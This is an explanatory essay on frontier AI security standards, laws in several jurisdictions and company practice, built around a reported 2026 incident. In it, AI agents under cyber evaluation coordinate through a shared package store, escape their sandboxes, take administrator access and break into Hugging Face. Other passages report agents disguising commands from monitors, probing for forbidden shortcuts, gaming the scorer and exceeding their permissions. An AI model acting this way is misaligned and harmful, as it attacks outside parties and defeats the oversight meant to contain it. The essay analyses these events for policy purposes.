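# Measuring and Enforcing AI Security Standards Beyond Legal and Industry Minimums

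## What AI security protects and what a security standard is

AI security protects AI models, the systems that run them and the people they affect from theft, tampering, misuse and unauthorised action, including action by the AI itself. A security standard sets out how strong that protection has to be and how to check it. Legislatures write some standards, companies adopt others because their competitors have, and researchers have proposed stricter ones. The stakes are highest at frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the limit of current capability. One of them, OpenAI, had a failure in July 2026 that involved nearly every part of this definition of AI security.

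### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In its test, ExploitGym, an AI agent (a model that can run commands and use tools as well as write text) receives a program with a known weakness and must produce a working attack. The agent proves the attack works by retrieving a hidden string, called the "flag". To see the models' full ability, OpenAI left off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests in its products. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no direct internet connection and no intended way to communicate with the other agents. A sandbox is a means of containment, which means keeping an AI system's actions within the computers and permissions its operators gave it.

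This containment had an opening through Artifactory, a commercial package store that OpenAI ran on its own research network. OpenAI let agents fetch the software packages they needed from Artifactory, which could reach the internet.

The trouble started in training, two months before the break-in. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an agent that lacked a file left a note in Artifactory on 12 May asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May some had made Artifactory send requests to the internet on their behalf, and an internal team noticed around then. On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, responders traced the activity to the evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run could continue. It went on until the agents' traffic brought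 Artifactory down on 4 July. OpenAI then took the service offline, closed the hole it had found, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

By 8 July agents had regained internet access through a different flaw and had a new message board, this time written in folder names. Some of them worked out that Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers, might hold material about their test. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The next day agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's production servers, and in under 13 hours they went from one compromised server process to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. They ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

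Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on 16 July, describes an autonomous agent system that left more than 17,000 recorded events. The company did not yet know whose model was behind it. OpenAI's own alarm came three days later and concerned agents that had taken administrator control of one of its research clusters. The two companies realized they were probably investigating the same attack only after OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them.

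METR, a research non-profit that evaluates frontier models, sent investigators into OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents in the attack. OpenAI and METR differ somewhat on the motive. OpenAI stresses that agents got stuck and looked for answers online. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. METR found that agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flags, but wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. It concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. If METR is right, securing the answer keys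 would not have removed the reason for the attack.

METR's staff acknowledge that their inquiry was limited. Three people spent six days on site, they relied on AI agents to read the transcripts despite calling those agents often unreliable, and OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside their remit. Most of what is known about the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's report shows that it missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

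The boundary between the sandboxes and the shared service failed. OpenAI had cut off the agents' direct internet access but let them reach a machine that was connected to the internet. It had also given many workloads the same Artifactory credential. Commentators disagree about how new any of this is. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a SANS Internet Storm Center bulletin for security professionals, comments that the lessons are old: isolate whatever executes code, grant as few permissions as possible, and keep credentials short-lived. OpenAI agrees about the fundamentals but calls the agents' abilities a critical shift. Both are partly right. The shared credential was an ordinary mistake with a known remedy. But Artifactory's maker did not know about several of its vulnerabilities, so no patches existed for them, and agents got back in through a new one two days after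 OpenAI had finished closing the last.

### What needs protecting, and from whom

Five things need protection at a frontier developer, and different attackers want different ones.

| What needs protecting | Why it matters | Who threatens it most |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model | Whoever copies them has the model | States, criminals, insiders |
| Algorithmic know-how: methods, code, experimental results | It lets a rival train a comparable model sooner and more cheaply | States and competitors, often through insiders |
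| Integrity of training | Altered data, code or rewards can change how the model behaves | States, insiders, the model itself |
| User data | It exposes the customers who supplied it | Criminals, states |
| Outsiders | A model can attack them, or help someone else to | The model itself, criminals who misuse it |

Weights are hard to protect because theft is irreversible. A company can change a stolen password, but it cannot take back a copied file, and the thief can run the model without the owner's filters. After the incident, OpenAI locked down the weights of the family of research models involved, moved them to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. Know-how is even harder to protect because some of it is in employees' heads.

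Training can go wrong without a saboteur. OpenAI found that in one training run behind the model that led the attack, agents probed their surroundings for forbidden shortcuts more often as the run went on, and the training process rewarded some of the successful attempts. In July, agents tampered in a cruder way, replacing a trusted software image in Artifactory's store with one of their own. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran the replacement.

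Hugging Face was the most affected of the outside companies, but the agents also took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running and used an account at a third company for storage. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face later reconstructed the intrusion and found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently linked to the cyber tests.

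Criminals mostly want money, so they target what they can sell or hold to ransom. States can spend years on one target and can recruit or coerce the people who work there. Insiders, whether staff or contractors, start with access that other attackers have to steal. A model under test is in much the same position as an insider because it already operates inside the system, where defences against outside intruders will not detect it. It can be a threat without malice. METR found agents that recognised the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway.

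### Security and safety

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing harm, whatever the cause. It overlaps with AI security, but neither contains the other. For example, the theft of a harmless model is a security failure but not a safety failure. People use the terms loosely, though. When the British government turned its AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute, SecurityInformed, a trade publication, described a focus on cyber-attacks, fraud and weapons. The institute describes its job as informing governments about the risks of advanced AI so that they can keep the public safe. Its name uses "security" to mean protecting the public from AI, while a developer's security team would more often mean protecting the AI from theft.

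The July incident was a failure of both. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the break-in mainly as a security matter, and later as the work of misaligned models, which pursue goals or use methods their developers did not intend. On 5 July the security team responded as it would to an intruder, by removing exposed credentials, blocking the known route and rebuilding the server. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI concedes that the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or see what the agents' communication meant. So the tests restarted with the same kind of agent facing the same impossible tasks.

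The lawsuits of at least eight US states over ChatGPT include an example of a safety problem that is not a security problem. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) lists dangerous medical advice among the states' allegations. If that allegation is true, better security would not have prevented the harm, because nobody broke in and the model stayed within its permissions by talking to users, as OpenAI built it to do.

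### What a standard consists of

A complete security standard has a goal, a set of controls, a test and a consequence. The goal states what must not happen. A control is a security measure that serves the goal, such as limiting who can read a model's weights. The test checks whether the controls work, and the consequence is what follows if they do not.

One security goal might be that no agent under test reaches an outside network. OpenAI had several controls for that in July. Its test of whether they worked consisted largely of alarms, and whoever was on call decided what to do about an alarm, which is how the late June run continued. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleges that this happened again. According to IBTimes UK's summary of the complaint, an agent left its sandbox on 20 September, and OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the training run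 went on for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. No court has tested the claim.

The test also has to remain reliable when the system being tested tries to undermine it. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two statements are in tension, and METR did not set out to check OpenAI's account.

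Standards also differ in what they prescribe.

Some standards prescribe controls, such as encrypting model weights or giving test machines no direct internet connection. An inspector can check such a rule in an afternoon. But these rules become outdated, and a company can fully comply with one and still have a security failure, as OpenAI did with test machines that had no direct connection.

Other standards prescribe a process, such as assessing threats, investigating every alarm, fixing what turns up and keeping records. Process rules adapt better to new threats, but an organization can meet them through diligent work that fails to stop the threat. In early July OpenAI's staff investigated, repaired the service, and reported the flaw to its maker within two days of the outage. An auditor checking the process might have passed much of that work, but agents had gotten out again by 8 July.

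A standard can instead prescribe a result, for example that no agent escapes containment. This comes closest to what people care about and lets the company choose how to achieve it, but compliance is hard to measure. A year without a known escape may mean strong containment, weak detection or good luck, and serious breaches are so rare that one can seldom tell which from the record alone.

Many written frameworks specify both activities and outcomes. For example, the functional approach in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, lists the categories of activity a developer must carry out and ties each to specified outcomes.

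### Five bars

None of this settles how high the goal should be. Five bars are on offer.

- The legal minimum is the security that statutes and regulations require.
- Industry practice is the security that comparable companies usually provide.
- Optimal security is the level at which one more unit of spending prevents exactly one unit of expected loss. It is private if the sum includes only the company's losses, and social if it includes everyone's.
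- Security against a named attacker is whatever it takes to stop a specified opponent, from an amateur to a state's best hackers. The research organisation RAND has built a scale of five security levels this way.
- Ethical outcomes are a bar set by what happens to people: who gets hurt, and whether anyone was entitled to expose them to the danger.

Parties to a dispute often appeal to different standards. California's attorney general accuses OpenAI of endangering the public and breaking state law. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. This reply appeals partly to industry practice, and it could be accurate without rebutting the accusation.

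An AI developer can meet the legal minimum and match industry practice but still fail a stricter security standard. In a hypothetical case, 300 of a developer's employees can copy the weights of its best model. No statute that applies to the developer limits that number, and its rivals give access to about as many people, so it meets the legal minimum and matches industry practice. But a criminal group able to bribe one of those 300 employees would get the weights, so the developer fails any standard that requires protection against such a group.

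Now suppose that closing the gap would cost $5 million a year and remove a 2% yearly chance of theft. A theft would cost the company $100 million and everyone else $1 billion. The company's own expected loss is $2 million a year, so it is better off financially leaving the gap open. But the expected loss to everyone, including the company, is $22 million a year, far more than the cost of closing the gap. Someone who judges by ethical outcomes would also want to know whether the people who could lose the $1 billion had any say in the decision.

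## What the law requires of AI developers' security

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each passed a law aimed at frontier developers. The three state laws require a company to publish a security policy and follow it, but leave the strength of that policy almost entirely to the company. The EU law sets a required level of protection but defines it vaguely. As of December 2026, the Californian and EU laws are in force, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

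| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Main duties fall on | Companies that train a model with over 10²⁶ operations and have over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
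| Duty on security | Describe how the company "approaches" securing weights | Describe "in detail" how it handles this | As California, plus a yearly audit | Ensure "adequate" protection |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

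### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The year before, he had vetoed SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of the new law.

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework that sets out which dangers trigger which safeguards. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten topics. These include the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased model weights from alteration or copying by insiders or outsiders, and the risk from the company's internal use of its own models, including a model that gets around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must also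 send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use.

By using the word "approaches", SB 53 leaves nearly everything to the company. The law does not name an attacker the company must stop, a control it must use or a limit on how many people may hold the weights. The legislature's findings mention developers taking "due care", but no operative clause requires it. The clause on weights also does not cover a frontier developer's algorithmic know-how or its users' data, which need protecting too, although privacy law covers some of the data.

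A company can redact parts of its framework to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity, so the public will probably see least of the part on security. The company can also weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The reporting duty is narrower than it sounds. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and the statute recognises four kinds:

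- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk.

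If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a developer's best model and nobody was hurt, the theft would not fit SB 53's clause on weights, and the developer might have nothing to report until the thief used the model to cause serious harm. A wider definition in SB 53 also covers property damage, but the statute uses it only to decide which employees its whistleblower rules protect.

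The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is also a hard case. No injury or damage near $1 billion appears in the accounts by OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face, so only the clause on deception could require a report. The agents' disguised commands might fall under that clause because the test wasn't designed to provoke deception, but a regulator would still have to show materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer's lawyer could argue in good faith that the law did not require a report.

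Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties, and only if a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a misleading statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

### New York and the word "reasonable"

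New York came close to a tougher law. The RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 required "reasonable" safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and safeguards, according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), in which the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues for stronger rules. The word "reasonable" would have let a court compare a company's security with what a careful developer would have done, much as in negligence law.

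Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the technology industry opposed the stronger guardrails the bill's sponsors wanted, and that the text Governor Kathy Hochul approved in December 2025 required less than the one the legislature had passed. She signed the final version, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, on 27 March 2026. It repeals the earlier article and replaces it with one that closely follows California's.

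California and New York require frameworks that cover the same ten topics, but New York requires a description "in detail", so a page of generalities that might pass in California could fail there. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the two frameworks identical, which is true of the topics but not of the detail required. New York also requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened, while California allows 15 days.

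New York's more important addition is a new office in the Department of Financial Services that will run the law. The office can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) gives the penalty for not filing as $1,000 a day. A separate bill published by the New York State Senate, which is still only a proposal, would require the office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028, strict enough to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". That would restore much of what the 2025 text lost.

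### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois's SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law follows the same core template as the California and New York laws. Unlike those laws, it also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says this requirement starts on 1 January 2028.

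The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) shows how the audit would work. The Senate adopted it on 21 May along with three other amendments, so the enacted wording may differ. The auditor and the developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer can ban note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls, meaning how it assigns and supervises responsibility. The developer publishes a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

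Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) correctly presents this as a move from transparency to verification, but the audit covers compliance with the section on frameworks and transparency reports. An auditor can establish that a company limits access to its model weights as its framework describes, but the audit clause doesn't require an opinion on whether those limits would prevent theft.

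### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act's security duty applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act sets its compute threshold at a tenth of the American one and has no minimum revenue requirement. Article 55 requires these providers to test their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

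A company can fail that last duty even if it is completely honest about its security, which is the main difference from the American laws. But the Act does not define "adequate". A recital says that protection should suit the circumstances and the risks, and lists dangers to consider, including accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the European Commission in July 2025, supplies some of the missing detail. Commitment 6 of its Safety and Security chapter starts with a "Security Goal", in which the company names the attackers it means to stop. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". The Code does not list state hackers, so the company initially decides whether to expect them. It could hardly call them unexpected if a foreign government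 would obviously want its model.

The company must then take "appropriate" measures to meet the goal. An appendix sets out objectives and gives measures for each:

- For the network, it lists multi-factor authentication, prompt software updates and similar basics.
- For the weights, it lists a register of every device and location that stores them, encryption, and restricted physical access to data centres.
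- Against insiders, it lists background checks on people who could get at the weights. The same part covers models that might copy themselves out, with sandboxes as a safeguard.
- To check that the rest works, it lists independent security reviews, red teams (people or AI systems hired to attack a system in order to test it) and rewards for outsiders who report flaws.

A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and it may phase measures in as a model grows more capable. The commitment doesn't apply to a model less capable than one with publicly downloadable weights, presumably because stealing it would add little danger. Signatories also promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days. The Code counts exfiltration of weights as such a breach, even if no one was hurt.

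Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused. Until a formal European standard exists, a signatory can rely on the Code to show that it complies with Article 55. Unlike meeting such a standard, signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance, and the Commission can still find a breach. A company that does not sign has the same duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. The Commission takes a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

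For a company with $20 billion in turnover, 3% is $600 million, far more than the penalties in the American laws. The Commission can also restrict a model or order it off the market. However, models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is uncertain how far the security duty would apply to an unreleased model like the one that led the July attack, even though the Code refers to a model's entire lifecycle.

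### Disclosure, process and result

Legal duties, like standards, can prescribe a process or a result. Laws can also require companies to disclose information.

| Kind of duty | The three states | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish a framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents; send summaries of internal risk assessments; make no misleading statements | Report serious incidents; give the Commission documentation |
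| Process | Follow the framework; review it every year; Illinois only: hire an auditor | Test models; assess and mitigate systemic risks; set a Security Goal and have the measures reviewed |
| Result | None that anyone outside the company sets | Adequate protection of the model and its physical infrastructure |

If a company's framework promised a specific result, such as that no criminal group will obtain its model weights, the duty to follow the framework could become a duty to achieve that result. But the company decides whether to make that promise, and under the state laws, making it only gives the company another way to break the law.

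### A weak policy, honestly kept

Suppose the hypothetical developer whose 300 employees can each copy the weights of its best model publishes a detailed framework that covers all ten topics. On security, the company discloses that 300 people have access, that each has signed a confidentiality agreement, that it does no background checks, and that its measures should stop casual thieves but would not stop an organised criminal group. All of this is true, and the company does exactly what it describes.

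A developer does not violate the text of SB 53 if it describes a weak approach to security in its framework, follows that approach and misleads nobody. The Attorney General could argue that such a weak framework is not a "compliant document", but the statute sets no minimum standard for a court to apply.

The same will be true in New York from January 2027, because the description is detailed. A rule from the new office could change that, and the proposed bill on minimum standards would do so if it passed.

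In Illinois, the auditor would have to report substantial compliance. The law provides for no consequence beyond the embarrassment that the published findings might cause the company.

In the EU, the developer has probably broken the law. If it signed the Code, its Security Goal had to cover insiders and outside attackers below state level, yet it admits in its own framework that it cannot stop an organised gang. If it did not sign, it would need to persuade the Commission that a confidentiality agreement adequately protects one of the world's most capable models. Its admission would be evidence against it.

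A rival company might give only 40 people access and check all their backgrounds, but promise in its framework to limit access to 30. It would be much harder to steal from than the first company, but it would have broken its own framework, which all three state laws punish. A cautious lawyer would tell both companies to promise less. The risk of public embarrassment encourages companies to promise more, and customers and insurers may too, but the statutes do not.

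Defenders of the Californian approach see this freedom as deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, argues that AI changes so fast that early rules risk entrenching ineffective policies, while delay could leave society exposed. It argues that SB 53 eases this dilemma by trusting companies to design their own practices and requiring them to disclose the evidence behind them, so that later laws can rest on better information. The report's writers have inside knowledge of the subject, and one now works at Anthropic and another at the California office that receives the incident reports.

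Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that such a law gives the public no recourse against a company that fails to protect them. The group wants agencies to be able to set and enforce standards. Its objection is stronger on security than on most other subjects. Uncertainty about what future models can do is a good reason to delay detailed rules about those models, but security engineers have known for decades that 300 people should not be able to copy a company's most valuable file. The case for gathering evidence also depends on the law producing it, and a law that does not require a developer to report stolen weights until someone is hurt will produce little evidence about theft. Ziosi and colleagues themselves want California to ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

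### Proposals in Washington and Canberra

The United States has no federal law of this kind. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* called federal action on AI regulation "absent" in July 2026, and in November Ziosi and colleagues still described the federal government as grappling with the questions. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to put advanced systems through a government testing programme before deploying them, but Congress has not passed it.

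A federal law could also remove protections, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. President Trump issued an executive order targeting state AI regulation days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but Congress could override one. If Congress adopted SB 53's requirements as the national standard, it might also stop states from requiring more.

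Australia's planned rules may turn out stricter. On 10 November 2026 its government said it would legislate mandatory protections for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties: to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, to identify and manage serious risks, to allow independent evaluation, to notify the government rapidly of incidents, to publish safety and security frameworks, and to respond to updated standards. A new regulator would enforce them with "significant penalties".

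The announcement came on the same day as the recommendations of a review into an OpenAI agent's infiltration of an Australian government health website. The government called the incident unacceptable and its disclosure inadequate, and accepted all 18 recommendations. One is to consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents that AI agents cause. Such a duty could cover an event like the July attack regardless of how many people were injured.

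There is no draft bill yet. The government has not said which companies the law would cover, when it would start, how large the penalties would be, what an independent evaluator could see or how strong the security controls must be. If the eventual law only requires companies to maintain controls of their own choosing, the developer with 300 copyists could comply in Australia as easily as in California.

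## What AI companies do in practice, and what weight common practice carries

The American state laws mostly hold a frontier developer to the safety framework it has written for itself, so how well it protects its models depends on what it chooses to promise and whether it keeps the promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Twenty companies had pledged to publish one, 16 at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four later. Eleven of the 12 frameworks include measures to keep model weights away from unauthorised people.

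### What the frameworks promise

Under most frameworks, the company names dangerous capabilities, tests its models for them, and promises stronger security once a model has one, because a thief could do more harm with such a model. The most common capabilities named are helping with biological weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and automating AI research.

The companies differ more on which thieves they mean to stop. The table gives one trigger for each of four companies, taken from the versions in METR's comparison. It uses RAND's security levels, where SL2 should stop opportunistic attackers and SL3 should stop organised criminals and insiders.

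| Company | What triggers stronger security | Attackers the company means to stop | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | A model that significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary staff, and states that attack widely without singling Anthropic out | States that target Anthropic; staff who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights |
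| OpenAI, version 2 | A model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | No attacker named; "appropriate security controls" | None stated |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | A model that helps groups with low to medium resources cause severe harm with such weapons | SL2 attackers; SL3 and SL4 attackers for models that speed up or automate AI research | None stated, but SL2 would not stop organised criminals or states |
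| Meta | A model that uniquely enables a catastrophic scenario | No attacker named; at the highest risk level, whatever protection is "technically feasible and commercially practicable" | None stated |

Anthropic was the most explicit of the four. It committed to judging its security by whether it was "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal weights. It excluded states that target it specifically, reasoning that a state able to mount such an attack would gain little from a model at that level. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it first applied the standard to a model, it also excluded insiders with access. The hypothetical developer whose 300 employees can copy the weights could therefore have met this standard, since it excludes those employees. The insider exclusion also fits poorly with the insider protections in the EU's Code of Practice.

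DeepMind presents its security levels as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that they would protect society only if every relevant developer matched them. OpenAI lists types of controls, such as access management and supplier checks, so a reader cannot tell which attackers could defeat its security while the company remained in compliance. xAI's framework states that its security is already sufficient to stop a motivated attacker who does not work for a state. None of the five companies committed in these documents to withstanding a leading intelligence service that had made it a priority target.

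Anthropic has since replaced its policy (in February 2026), and Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI planned to revise its own.

### What outsiders know about actual security

Public evidence of how secure AI companies are consists mostly of informed guesses. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), Jeffrey Ladish put most AI labs between SL2 and SL3, meaning that they could stop most opportunistic attackers but had incomplete protection against well-resourced criminals and almost none against capable states. Ladish, who runs the non-profit Palisade Research, worked on security at Anthropic until 2022 and described his knowledge of the company since then as an outsider's.

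Fifteen months later, Lisa Thiergart gave a similar estimate in *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk on data centres and model weights. She co-leads a group of about 40 people working out how American labs could reach SL5, the top of the scale. She thought that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. She added that nobody states this publicly.

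Both speakers know the field, and their estimates agree. But neither named a company's level or described a test, and both were arguing for more spending on security. They belong to a small community and may have drawn on some of the same conversations. The near-identical range could mean that the labs barely improved between early 2024 and mid-2025, or that SL2 to SL3 is the usual answer people in the field give. Both estimates also predate the July 2026 attack, and the industry can change a lot in 18 months.

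Published ratings add little information about security. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+, in its July 2025 *AI Safety Index*. Its reviewers judge safety as a whole, largely from public documents and companies' survey answers, so the grade doesn't show whether a thief could steal the model weights.

The companies' own statements are more detailed, but the companies are assessing themselves. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on weight security and on sandboxes for training and tests. It also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the risk assessment. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* marks one goal as complete almost three months early. The goal was to build an automated way of finding prompts that defeat the company's biological and chemical weapons filters, at least as good as the outsiders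 it pays to look for them. This may be a real achievement, but Anthropic set the goal, did the work and judged the result. The goal also concerned misuse of the model, not theft.

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that in November 2026 chief executive Dario Amodei said Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that this was representative of what AI tools were finding across the industry. The figure is awkward for the company, which makes it credible. One cannot judge how secure the systems were from this number without knowing how serious the issues were, but it does suggest that a developer with a reputation for caution had been running systems with thousands of flaws it did not know about.

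Incidents are better evidence than any of this, because they show what a company's controls failed to stop. Thiergart recalls an engineer who took more than 500 documents on chip design from Google. The July attack exposed OpenAI's shared credential, a weakness no framework would have disclosed. But the public learns only of attacks that somebody noticed. Ladish says that comparing leaked American intelligence records with public disclosures shows that most state attacks never come to light, so the lack of a known theft of a frontier model's weights is weak evidence that none has happened.

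### Practice moved both ways in 2026

Anthropic published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), if the company lacks a significant lead over a competitor, it no longer promises to pause.

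Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry. It commits the company to a roadmap of safety goals and to regular risk reports, some with external review, and an appendix covers commitments related to competitors. In April, Anthropic strengthened the review process by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with a say in choosing the board, request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic now discloses more than it did before, but its commitments are less binding.

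A reasonable argument for the change is that a company that stops alone while its rivals continue may lose its influence over the field without making the dangerous model any less likely to appear. But if every company reasons this way, each one's caution depends on the least cautious of its leading competitors. METR had counted eight frameworks, including Anthropic's, that set conditions for halting development, and one company's revision was enough to weaken that common practice.

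Practice became stricter after the summer's incidents. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release. It later explained in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had held back its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

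After an agent's escape on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved a model it had planned to release publicly in October, which had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests.

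On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, and he said no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, had built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and was replacing outside software with its own. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial in an industry where a few months separate the leading American companies. He also said he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

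These pauses went beyond what outsiders could have demanded. Anthropic delayed its model nine months after giving up its pledge to do so, even though Amodei described its lead as short. In this case, the company acted more cautiously than its written policy required. But a company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it likes, and most of what the public knows about the pauses comes from the companies that made them.

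### The White House accord and the Paris call

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the four layers of control that each company agreed to put in place:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from hacking into systems.
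2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures the company acts on them.

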